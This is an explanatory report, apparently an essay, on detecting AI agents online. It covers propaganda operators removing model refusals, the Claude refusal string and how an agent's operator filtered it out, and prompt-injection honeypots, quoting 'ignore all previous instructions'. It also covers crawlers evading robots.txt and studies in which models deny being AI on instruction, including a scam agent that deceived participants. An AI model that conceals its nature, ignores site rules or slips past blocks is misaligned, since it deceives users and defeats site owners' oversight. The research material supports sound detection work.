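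Dougan said he disliked Western models because he considered them biased, and he may also have wanted to be independent of companies that could ban him. There is no sign that he was trying to defeat a test for refusals.

### What the new models left behind

The mistakes continued after the change of models. One article ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Another included the model's reply that the text it had received was confusing and that it needed more context, with one sentence beginning "As an AI chatbot". This fits the evidence that a model can keep identifying itself as an AI after its refusals are removed.

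Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals may have made the errors more likely by weakening the models' ability to follow instructions. Many of the errors occurred when the operators wanted an article in JSON, a format that other programs can read. But removing refusals usually does little harm to a model's other abilities, and the suspected models have only about 8 billion parameters, so their small size could explain the errors just as well. The operators had also left many traces when they used OpenAI's models, which suggests that they checked their articles carelessly in both periods.

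Icard and colleagues provide the best count of these traces. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop websites, dated from December 2024 to December 2025 and mostly after the reported switch. They had a language model search the articles for text that the operator presumably never meant to publish.

The model flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task or constraints, 81 were written in an adopted role, often that of someone with more than 30 years of experience in some field, and 42 contained stray English. One article included a ten-point checklist of the writing model's instructions, marked as completed, such as condemning the Ukrainian president and speaking well of Vladimir Putin. These numbers are approximate, because nobody checked the search against human judgements.

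A search for leftover text would thus have found some on 50 of the 84 sites. Most of the examples came from a model following its instructions. Searching for such text is still worthwhile, but it detects careless publishing rather than safety training, and a better filter would defeat it whatever model the operator used.

### Evidence from outside the company

Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's claim about Llama. Their method relies on language models' tendency to change AI-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. If a Llama 3 model wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama 3 models should alter them less than they alter articles by French journalists. Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite both sets of articles and measured how many characters changed.

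All three Llama models behaved as predicted, as did Mistral and a model built on it, although nobody had suspected either of those two. Mistral showed the largest difference. A Qwen model showed no significant difference, and a Gemma model altered the CopyCop articles more than the journalists' work.

The result is consistent with Llama 3 but does not rule out Mistral. It also provides little evidence about refusals, because one of the three Llama models was Meta's ordinary version with its safety training intact, and the method cannot show whether the network used that version or an uncensored one. The two sets of articles also differ in more than authorship, since one is propaganda and the other is mainstream journalism.

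In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's computers. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, reports that the files include a reconstruction of a program Dougan wrote himself to spread disinformation articles in bulk with AI. The German investigative outlet Correctiv checked samples of the files against other data. The leak supports the view that Dougan built his own publishing system instead of pasting articles from a chatbot by hand.

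*Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) also supports the link to the GRU. Hock writes that a man whom earlier reports place in a GRU unit regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for the fake websites. Those payments date from 2022 and 2023, before Meta released Llama 3, so they cannot confirm who paid for servers to run it.

Years of exposure have not stopped the network. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* documents three more impersonations in June and July 2026, all aimed at a new data centre.

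### Operators who stay with hosted models

Unlike CopyCop, many serious operators still use hosted models. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT for an influence campaign. The same article mentions Russian-speaking criminals who used the coding assistant Cursor to break into seven companies that year. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, OpenAI also found that Rybar, a pro-Russian network, had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments in several languages. One of the posts received 150,000 views.

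Some operators return even after a provider has exposed them, as an operation called Stop News did with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, its operators routinely pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a video script, then a French translation, and finally a description and hashtags to help people find the video.

Someone at an honest broadcaster might make every one of those requests, so a hosted model has little reason to refuse them unless the Russian text is plainly unacceptable. The operator gets what they need, and no refusal appears online. This is another reason *d* may be low for propaganda, even when the operator uses a model with all its safety training. The fox8 operator, by contrast, asked for openly abusive text and got hundreds of refusals.

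We cannot estimate from these cases what share of operators use hosted models, because OpenAI can examine only what its own customers do. If 19 out of 20 operators ran open-weight models privately, OpenAI's reports on misuse of ChatGPT would still cover only people who used ChatGPT. We can infer little more about *r* from such reports than that it is above zero.

Even operators who appear in the reports may do part of their work with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly encounters operators who seem to use several models. One operation of probable Russian origin used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's model. An operator could similarly use a hosted model for translation and a refusal-free one to write insults, in which case the hosted model's provider would see only the translation work and no refusals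 would appear in public.

Outside investigators can find operators who run their own models, but mainly those who leave traces or discuss their work publicly. Dougan discussed his models in public and showed part of his software on television. If an operator left no traces and said nothing, investigators would have to work from the text alone. Icard and colleagues needed an average of 95.5 hours of GPU time for each model they tested, and they still could not tell which one had written the articles.

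## Web pages that tell AI agents to stop

Researchers found the fox8 botnet because its bots had accidentally posted a model's refusals. A website owner can also try to provoke a refusal by adding text to a page meant to stop visiting agents. In early 2026 some owners did this to Claude, Anthropic's family of hosted models, using a string of characters that Anthropic had published for another purpose.

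### The Claude refusal string

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check Claude's answers as Claude writes them, to cut off any that break its rules. The developer's software then receives a code that means "refusal", which at first came with no explanation. Claude keeps refusing until the developer removes the offending text from the conversation, so software that isn't prepared for a refusal can get stuck. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* therefore offered a string that triggered a refusal on demand, which let developers test their software without writing a prohibited request.

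Claude also stopped when it read the string on a web page. In January 2026 the blogger Aphyr, who was getting a lot of AI-written spam, added the string to every page of a personal site. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside text formatted as computer code. It could also take days to take effect, because Claude often answers from a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one. By 13 February the string was also in *of agents and refusals* (2026), on another personal site. The site's owner wrote there that it had "made the rounds" a couple of days earlier.

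The string did not affect human visitors unless they had asked Claude to summarise the page. But it was a poor way to detect agents, because an account that stops replying may belong to a person who has lost interest.

### An agent on Wikipedia

In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and created several articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent soon replied that it was built with Claude. An editor then posted the string on the agent's talk page, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account, though blocked accounts can usually still post on their own talk pages.

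*The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog, describes what happened from the operator's side. The agent fetched the talk page on a schedule, and each fetch ended its session. The logs showed policy violations rather than errors, so the operator first suspected the agent's task and took Wikipedia off its list of goals, which didn't help. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then changed the code to replace the string before Claude could read it, and cleared the stored conversation, which still contained the string.

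Less than a week after the block, an editor asked the agent what its purpose was, and it answered at length. Someone posted the string again, but this time the agent continued and complained that the editors were interfering with its participation. One editor searched the public record of the operator's code and found a change between the two attempts, which supports the agent's account.

The string had therefore worked for about a week, against an operator who wasn't expecting it. It didn't help the editors detect the agent, since they had already recognised it from its writing and its admission. Losing its editing rights, including those to its talk page, finally kept the agent off Wikipedia, and would have done so whatever model it ran on.

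### Why the string stopped working

Only Claude responded to the string. Anthropic's service produced the refusal, so an agent running an open-weight model on the operator's machine would have read the string as meaningless text. For this test, *r* in the earlier formula is the share of agents that run on Claude and whose operators do not filter out the string. This must be much smaller than the share that run on refusing models in general.

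The string was easy to filter out because it was always the same. A reader of Aphyr's post predicted almost at once that someone would release a tool to do it. The Wikipedia agent wrote in its post that it had submitted such a filter to NanoClaw, the agent software it ran on, to be active by default. That default would protect even operators who had never heard of the string.

Honest developers also had good reasons to filter the string. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a company that uses Claude to check documents. Anyone could hide the string in a document's footer and end the check before it examined anything. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* adds that malware had already used the technique.

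These problems gave Anthropic a reason to end the behaviour, whatever site owners wanted, and Frichette reports that it had done so by May 2026. By 13 May the string had also disappeared from the documentation page, then called *Streaming refusals*. A reader on the forum Tildes had earlier suggested in *Blocking Claude* that Anthropic could ignore the string in fetched pages but keep it working in developers' own prompts.

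Even a genuine refusal by Claude no longer has to stop an agent. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can have a declined request retried automatically on another Claude model. Anthropic recommends no second model for some kinds of request, and those refusals stand. But in many cases the operator's software gets an answer, and nobody outside sees that the first model declined.

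### Instructions planted for AI readers

A website owner can also plant an ordinary instruction and see whether a visitor follows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The best-known wording is "ignore all previous instructions". The technique exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, which remains after abliteration and which operators need for an agent to be useful.

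In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used prompt injection to look for AI agents that break into computers. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, ran a honeypot (a decoy system meant to attract attackers) on ten internet addresses in various countries and gave it domain names that suggested government or defence work. They planted instructions in the login message, the output of common commands and some of the files.

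An ordinary attack program runs a fixed script and cannot act on an English sentence, so a visitor that followed a planted instruction was either a language model or a person. Reworr and Volkov measured response time to tell the two apart. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Response time alone would not have identified language models, because most ordinary attack programs were just as fast.

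The wording also mattered. In trials against an agent running GPT-4o, "ignore previous instructions" generally worked less well than a message written to look like an important note from the agent's user.

In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in, and in 8 of them the visitor followed a planted instruction. One of the 8 visitors often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person who played along. *Hunting for AI Hackers* gave an earlier count of seven possible agents, which had only followed a planted instruction, and one confirmed agent, which had also passed the speed test. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public page of running totals, listed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 possible agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 possible agents came from seven internet addresses, so they may have had fewer than 14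 operators.

That is about one possible agent in every 1.2 million attempts. AI agents were probably rare among such attackers at the time, but we cannot tell from the count how rare, because an agent that ignored the planted instructions looked like an ordinary program. The count also covers only one kind of server and ends before most of the progress of 2026.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Operators can also tell an agent how to recognise a honeypot. In one study the paper cites, an attacking agent identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the clues to look for, and 19% of the time when they did not.

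Pasquini and colleagues therefore built traps that work without injected instructions. A decoy service offers something an attacker wants, such as login credentials, but first requires the agent to name its model and write a short record of the change it is making. Models word and organise these records differently, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. With 15 candidate models, the traps identified the right one 90% to 92% of the time. When six models were told to give a false name, the names were useless, but their writing still helped to identify them.

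This method does not depend on safety training, because a refusal-free model also has to write the record. But it assumes that the visitor is an agent and only identifies which model it runs on, whereas human verification has to determine whether the visitor is an agent at all. The classifier picks the closest match from a set of known models, so it would misidentify a modified model outside that set.

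Planted instructions and refusal tests tend to fail on different models. A hosted model with thorough safety training may refuse offensive requests and also ignore planted instructions, so only the refusal test catches it. An operator who chooses an older open-weight model to avoid refusals may get one that still follows planted instructions. This helps website owners, but probably only temporarily, since developers of open-weight models also have reason to train against prompt injection.

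### robots.txt

Since 1994, website owners have used robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) should not visit. As *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, following the file is voluntary, and an owner who has never heard of a particular crawler can exclude it only by excluding all crawlers. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) found 71 domains that had excluded all crawlers.

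*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that most of the large AI companies' crawlers obeyed the file. Seven did, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, while Bytespider read the file and ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers from smaller operators, 20 never requested the file, and only one both requested and obeyed it.

Later figures come mainly from TollBit, a company that charges AI bots for access to publishers' pages. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3%. Digiday reported that the share was 30% by the fourth quarter. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* covers the first half of 2026, but its figure of about 15% is for one region and one type of bot, so it isn't evidence that compliance improved. TollBit has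 a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, but its count may miss bots that pass for human visitors.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over robots.txt began in August 2025, when Cloudflare published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, could still read their pages even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and set up rules to block them.

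To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files. It also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity still described their content in detail. Cloudflare reported that after a block, a second crawler visited, posing as Chrome on a Mac and using addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated that the second crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawler. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the hidden crawler.

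Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had either blamed it for someone else's traffic or wanted publicity, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. It said that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity's own share was under 45,000 a day. In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), it also argued that fetching a page for a user is fundamentally different from crawling. It contrasted AI assistants with the bots of the early web, which indexed sites according to rules set by the sites' owners.

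If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overstated the hidden traffic about a hundredfold. That would not explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites, which hardly anyone else had a reason to visit. Its own occasional use of BrowserBase might explain them, but Perplexity would still have read the pages through a browser that did not identify itself. Both companies have a stake in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity needs access to pages.

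### Pages fetched for a user

OpenAI and Google have since taken positions similar to Perplexity's argument about users. In the same 2025 test, Cloudflare praised OpenAI because ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, read robots.txt and stopped when told to. PPC Land reports that in December 2025, OpenAI deleted the statement in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. OpenAI now states that robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. Google took a similar position in March 2026.

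Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse*) asked AI services about pages on two of their own websites and recorded every request. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it. Chen and colleagues saw no robots.txt requests from xAI's fetcher, but they could not have recognised one because that fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary Mac browser. xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks.

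The robots.txt files in this study allowed everything, so the study shows which fetchers check the file but not which would obey a ban. However, a fetcher that never checks the file could obey a ban only by accident. As with the Claude string, a signal that had worked in 2025 stopped working because the vendor, in this case OpenAI, changed its policy, and site owners could do nothing about it.

Agents that do read the rules may still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) asked agents to collect data from websites and checked whether they followed the sites' rules. GPT, OpenAI's model, fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, yet complied in only 14.2% of cases. When agents scraped sites that explicitly prohibited it, in 69.7% of the reasons they gave, they relied on robots.txt allowing it and disregarded the terms. Site owners could prevent some of this by making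 the two documents agree.

### What a voluntary signal can still do

Voluntary signals are still useful for managing agents whose developers want to cooperate. Anthropic has separate names for the bots that collect training data, build its search index and fetch pages for users, and says all three obey robots.txt. A site owner can therefore keep pages out of training and still let Claude's users read them. In October 2026 Anthropic also began recognising a general "no AI training" signal. In its policy on these bots, Anthropic also says they will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, but the policy doesn't cover the browsers that Claude uses to complete tasks for users, which are closer to the agents that post comments and fill in forms.

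A signal can also justify enforcement. Cloudflare could call Perplexity's visits to the test sites a violation because the owner had stated its wishes, and it then used technical blocks that worked without Perplexity's consent. Blocking an agent by name still requires the agent to identify itself honestly, so some agents, including ChatGPT's, now sign their requests cryptographically.

The legal value of a signal is less certain. *Putting GenAI on Notice* says it is not clearly illegal to ignore robots.txt, and looks to notice and contract law instead. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites legal research arguing that violations may have legal consequences. A published rule at least makes it harder for a company to claim it did not know the owner objected.

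US courts have not settled how far a site can insist that agents identify themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a retailer that won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce that an AI agent was active. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026. The retailer knew which company to sue, but the owner of a site full of anonymous comments would first have to find out who runs the agents.

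## Asking a chat partner whether it is an AI

Website owners can plant text for agents to read, but someone in a chat can just ask whether they are talking to an AI, which takes no technical knowledge. This only works if the model answers truthfully, which depends on both its training and the operator's instructions.

### What people ask

In April 2026 *RealityTest* asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether a chat partner was a human or an AI. Each participant read or heard the last message of an imagined conversation, for example with a bank, a dating match or a charity seeking donations, and typed or recorded a reply. The study collected 3,152 replies in five languages.

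Only 31% of the replies asked directly whether the partner was a human or an AI. Another 18% asked about the partner's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% asked for something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call. About 3% tried to exploit a known weakness of language models, for instance by telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions and give a pancake recipe. The largest group, 37%, did not probe. Some of these people continued or ended the conversation, and others misunderstood the task and wrote things like "I would ask if it was an AI".

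Participants asked directly least often in the dating, social media and financial scam scenarios, where a wrong guess could do the most harm. The researchers suggest that people on a dating site may be afraid of offending a real match. People probably ask even less often outside a survey, because survey participants were told to be suspicious. The judges in Jones and Bergen's trial, whose task was to tell the person from the program, asked directly in only 19% of games.

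### How often models admit it

The researchers then asked 17 text models the direct questions and played recordings of them to 6 speech models. Each model played a role, such as a customer service agent, with no instructions about whether to reveal that it was an AI. Another model graded the answers and counted only clear admissions, not jokes or changes of subject.

The text models admitted to being an AI in 8% (Mistral Large) to 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of cases, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Models from the same developer could differ greatly, with GPT-4o admitting it 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The seven open-weight models averaged about 28% and the ten hosted ones about 44%, but the groups overlapped so much that a model's type is a poor predictor of how it will answer. Two of the hosted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, admitted it no more often than Meta's open-weight Llama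 3.3.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of model did. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI only 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Text models admitted it in 72% of cases when their role was to collect information, but in only 23% when they played a part in a financial scam and 17% on a dating site. People are also least likely to ask the question in those last two situations.

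### One instruction to conceal

All of these rates come from tests in which the operator had not tried to hide anything. The researchers also varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models, in English only. The six models admitted to being an AI in 75% to 91% of cases when they had no role to play, and in 52% to 78% when they had one. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% without a role to less than 5% with that sentence.

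Two other studies report quite different figures, mainly because they tested something different. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models four questions about their knowledge and expertise, such as how they had acquired it. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of answers. When Diep instructed them to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a musician or a small business owner, the average fell to 36.2%, and some models described medical training they had never had.

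None of Diep's questions asked whether the model was an AI, so a model could leave this out without denying it. Diep also counted indirect acknowledgements, such as a description of the model's training, which *RealityTest* might have graded as evasive. The 36.2% therefore measures how often models volunteered that they were AIs while playing a human expert. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, so the models could acknowledge being AIs in that role but often didn't.

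For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built an agent that imitated romance scammers, with a detailed human persona and an instruction never to reveal that it was an AI. They ran it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The agent did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. This test is much closer to *RealityTest*'s trial of the concealing sentence than to its main comparison of models.

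| Study | Question | Model's instructions | Answers that admit to being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest*, main comparison | Direct | A role, nothing about concealment | 8% to 92%, depending on the text model |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | Direct | "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |
| Diep | About expertise | A human professional's biography | 36.2% on average |
| Gressel and colleagues, scam agent | Direct | A human persona and a ban on revealing it | 0% |

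Open-weight models are one cause of this test's failure, but it would fail without them. The three models in the scam study were all hosted, with their safety training intact, so an operator can defeat the test with one sentence, without downloading a model. If all 1,000 agents in the first section's example ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and their operators all added the concealing sentence, asking directly would expose fewer than 50 of them.

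### What a denial is worth

An admission is still good evidence that a chat partner is an AI, because few people claim to be one except as a joke. A denial is much weaker evidence that the partner is human. Suppose half of someone's chat partners are agents and humans always deny being one. If 90% of agents admit it when asked, a partner who denies it has only a 9% chance of being an agent. If just 5% admit it, the chance is 49%, almost the same as the 50% chance before asking.

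People may still find a denial reassuring. In the main experiment of Gressel and colleagues' scam study, 22 people chatted for a week with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was the agent. When one participant became suspicious and asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, the agent replied that it was typing in between work projects, and the participant believed it. By the end, participants trusted the agent more than the human partner, and 46% tried an app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which, so people had noticed clues but explained them away at the time. The sample was small and mostly from a university.

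### Disclosure by design

Developers could try to make models answer truthfully whatever the operator's instructions. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every conversational model should state clearly that it is an AI whenever a user asks directly. The rule covers "Are you a human?" but not "Are you my girlfriend?", since a model can play a girlfriend without lying about being an AI. People who enjoy role-play would not have to read constant reminders, and anyone in doubt could ask.

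The proposal trains the model itself to say it is an AI when asked, because a company can leave a label off its website and a phone call cannot display one. Developers could reward honest answers during training, or train the model to treat disclosure as a rule that no operator's instruction can override. They could also add a filter that recognises questions about identity and blocks evasive answers.

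Gausen and colleagues considered but rejected a fixed "safe word" that would always make a model identify itself. Inexperienced users might never hear of it, and developers in different countries might not agree on one. An operator retraining a model would also know which input to target, which is much the same weakness the Claude refusal string had.

Current models are far from meeting the proposal. In Gausen and colleagues' own tests of six text models, most disclosed that they were AIs nearly every time when they were ordinary assistants. With a simple persona, most did so in fewer than half their answers, and in under 1.5% when the instructions also forbade it. When the researchers added a sentence requiring disclosure but left the ban in place, the rate stayed below 25%.

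Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure built into a model is the only safeguard that deployers cannot remove on their own. That may become true of hosted models, whose providers control both the training and any filters. But an operator who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out the filter and retrain the model to say that it is human, just as operators already remove refusals. Because the proposal would make concealment harder on hosted models, it would also give operators a new reason to switch to open-weight ones.

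It also doesn't help people who never ask. The paper gives the example of scammers who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the caller is an AI.

### What disclosure laws can require

The European Union's AI Act and California's BOT Act both require services to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. California's law took effect in July 2019, and the AI Act's transparency obligations start on 2 August 2026, according to *RealityTest*. Gausen and colleagues write that neither law gives much guidance on how to disclose this reliably in a live conversation, and that a small line of text on a chat page may satisfy the rules while few users notice it.

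These laws work best against operators that can be identified and located and that have something to lose. A bank that instructs its chatbot to claim to be human risks a penalty, and a customer's saved transcript could serve as evidence. This is useful because most of the uncertain encounters that people described in *RealityTest*'s survey were with customer service.

Romance scammers already break more serious laws. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are ever caught. Making it illegal to conceal the use of AI would therefore hardly change what they do. A law can affect these operators only indirectly, for example by requiring providers to train their hosted models to ignore instructions to conceal that they are AI. That might help for a time, since the interviews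 showed that scam compounds already use commercial models. But it would have the same limit as the voluntary proposal once a developer released a model's weights.

### Asking for a forbidden sentence

Some people ask a chat partner to write something a safety-trained model will refuse to write, usually a slur or an insult, instead of asking whether it is an AI. The idea dates from the early days of ChatGPT. National Review's *Why You Can't Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What* describes pranksters who asked a chatbot whether it would be ethical to say a slur if that were the only way to defuse a nuclear weapon. The chatbot always answered that it would not. But Lawfare reported that getting ChatGPT to produce bigoted text was "not very difficult" for someone trying to trick it.

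The closest thing to a measurement comes from Jannai and colleagues' online game, where players who made requests that models usually refuse were slightly better than average at spotting bots. That result combines requests for offensive language with requests for illegal advice, so it doesn't show how well asking for a forbidden sentence works on its own. Players also chose their own strategies, and those who thought of this one may have been better at the game anyway.

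However, the game's rules may have made the test look weaker than it is. A moderation service removed offensive text from the bots' answers and ended the chat as soon as a player wrote something it flagged. A human who agreed to write a slur would therefore have ended the conversation instead of passing the test. The bots could also decline for reasons a person might have. One played a kind veterinarian from Honolulu who tries not to swear, and others left the chat when a player offended them. According to AI21 Labs, the company behind the game, some players took politeness as a sign of a bot, which would make many real people look like bots too.

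Outside a game, people have better reasons to decline. A customer service worker could lose their job over a slur, and a dating site user could lose their account. Others will find the request repellent and stop replying. More people would write a milder sentence, but more models would too, so with any sentence the tester has to balance the risk of wrongly flagging people against the risk of missing models.

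Hosted models can also be rude when their role calls for it. In *Are You Human?*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) instructed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta to play a scammer posing as a rude, short-tempered tax official, and all of them complied. The models might still have refused to write a slur, but their compliance makes an insult poor evidence that a chat partner is human. An operator can also make a real refusal sound human by telling the model to turn down such requests in a few casual words, without apologizing or mentioning a policy.

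A request for a slur may still catch some abliterated models, but the tester can't tell that refusal from a decent person's.

### Questions that models used to get wrong

Capability tests avoid these problems, because the right answer offends nobody and does not depend on safety training. *Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a set of single questions, called FLAIR, that were easy for people and hard for models. One asked how to spell "peach" after replacing p with m, e with a, a with n, c with g and h with o. The answer is "mango", but GPT-3.5 wrote "mnong". Other questions involved counting a letter in a string, counting islands on a small map made of characters, or recognising pictures drawn with text characters.

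Ten people answered ten questions of each type and scored 94% to 100%. The models tested were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models, two of them versions of Llama 2. GPT-4, the best of them, got 21% of the counting questions and 8% of the substitutions right. Working step by step raised its substitution score to 56%. When the researchers told it to write a computer program instead, it scored 100% on counting, substitution, the map and a task that involved random edits to a string. It still failed only on the text pictures. The paper that introduced FLAIR therefore also showed how a model could solve four of its question types.

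FLAIR also included questions that models answered much better than people, such as listing all the US state capitals or multiplying two four-digit numbers within ten seconds. The models got at least 93% of these right, while people got 6% or less. An operator can tell the model to say it doesn't know the answer, but models do not always manage this. In Jones and Bergen's trial, judges who based their choice on what a partner did not know were among the most accurate.

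A year later, Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky tried 210 challenges on nine leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, while the models played a car salesman or the tax scammer. Puzzles like FLAIR's exposed the model 78.4% of the time. Some prompts tried to make the model drop its role, much like the instructions that website owners plant, but these worked only 22.9% of the time. Telling the models how to handle the challenges reduced the overall rate of exposure from about 43% to between 21% and 29%.

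The puzzles succeeded partly because of how the researchers scored them. Models often ignored a puzzle and went on selling cars, and the researchers counted this as exposing the model as an AI, though a busy human salesman might do the same. The human participants had no role to play and were paid to solve the puzzles, yet they got 22% wrong, even after the researchers excluded 37 of the 93 participants for using AI or rushing.

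At those rates, a website that flagged everyone who failed one puzzle would catch about 780 of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example, but it would also flag 2,200 of the 10,000 humans. Only 26% of the flagged accounts would be AI. Giving a second puzzle to those who failed the first would clear many of the humans, but it would inconvenience all 2,200.

In a separate trial of the role-breaking prompts, the study also found that 20 of 41 paid participants were using language models to answer. Their fluent replies in Zulu and Hmong revealed this.

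### How current models do

Results for current models on FLAIR's questions are hard to find, but most of the questions have probably stopped working. GPT-4 had to be told to write a program, which agents now do unprompted. Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky expected that access to outside tools might soon make their puzzles obsolete. A small open-weight model without such tools may still miscount letters, so the puzzles could catch agents built on these models for a while longer.

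Questions about images remained useful for longer in telling people from AIs. A suspicious person could send a picture and ask what is in it, though *RealityTest* found that few people ask for anything like this. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested six leading models on 85 questions that require scanning an image carefully, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

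Removing a model's refusals would not help an operator with these questions, because the obstacle is the model's limited vision. The questions are also much fairer to humans than the 2024 puzzles. But developers have released stronger models since July, and they can train new ones on the published questions. The test also requires a chat that accepts pictures and a partner willing to count loops for a stranger.

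## AI agents that answer online surveys

Researchers who run online surveys usually can't follow up an odd answer with another question, as a suspicious person in a chat could, because hundreds of people fill in the same form unsupervised and the researchers see only what they submit. The researchers also pay for every completed form, which gives operators a reason to send AI agents.

### Why paid surveys attract automation

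Many researchers recruit participants through Prolific, a company that specialises in academic studies, or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The surveys pay little, but automating them costs less. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) estimates that an agent running on a commercial model can complete a typical survey for about five cents. At that cost, the agent's operator keeps about 97% of a $1.50 payment. With an open-weight model on the operator's own machine, each extra survey costs almost nothing.

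People cheated on paid surveys before language models existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the researcher Litman found social networks where people traded advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts where they bought and sold MTurk worker accounts. Litman concluded that the apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Clumsy answers are therefore poor evidence of an AI agent, which would probably write better ones.

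The usual defence is the attention check, which catches people who click without reading by asking a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as an instruction to select "disagree" for the third option. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that such safeguards date from a time when the main worry was human error. Against AI agents, an attention check is a capability test of something language models do very well.

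### Three commercial agents and 270 runs

Safety-behaviour tests looked more promising in early 2026. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested the browser agents of Claude, Gemini and Perplexity with a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. One version of the survey was ordinary, one asked participants to agree not to use AI, and one blocked copying and pasting. In each run, they told the agent to fill in the survey, to fill it in for someone with strong views on new technology, or to complete it naturally without being detected. They ran every combination ten times.

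| Survey version | Claude completed | Gemini completed | Perplexity completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asks for answers without AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Blocks copying and pasting | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

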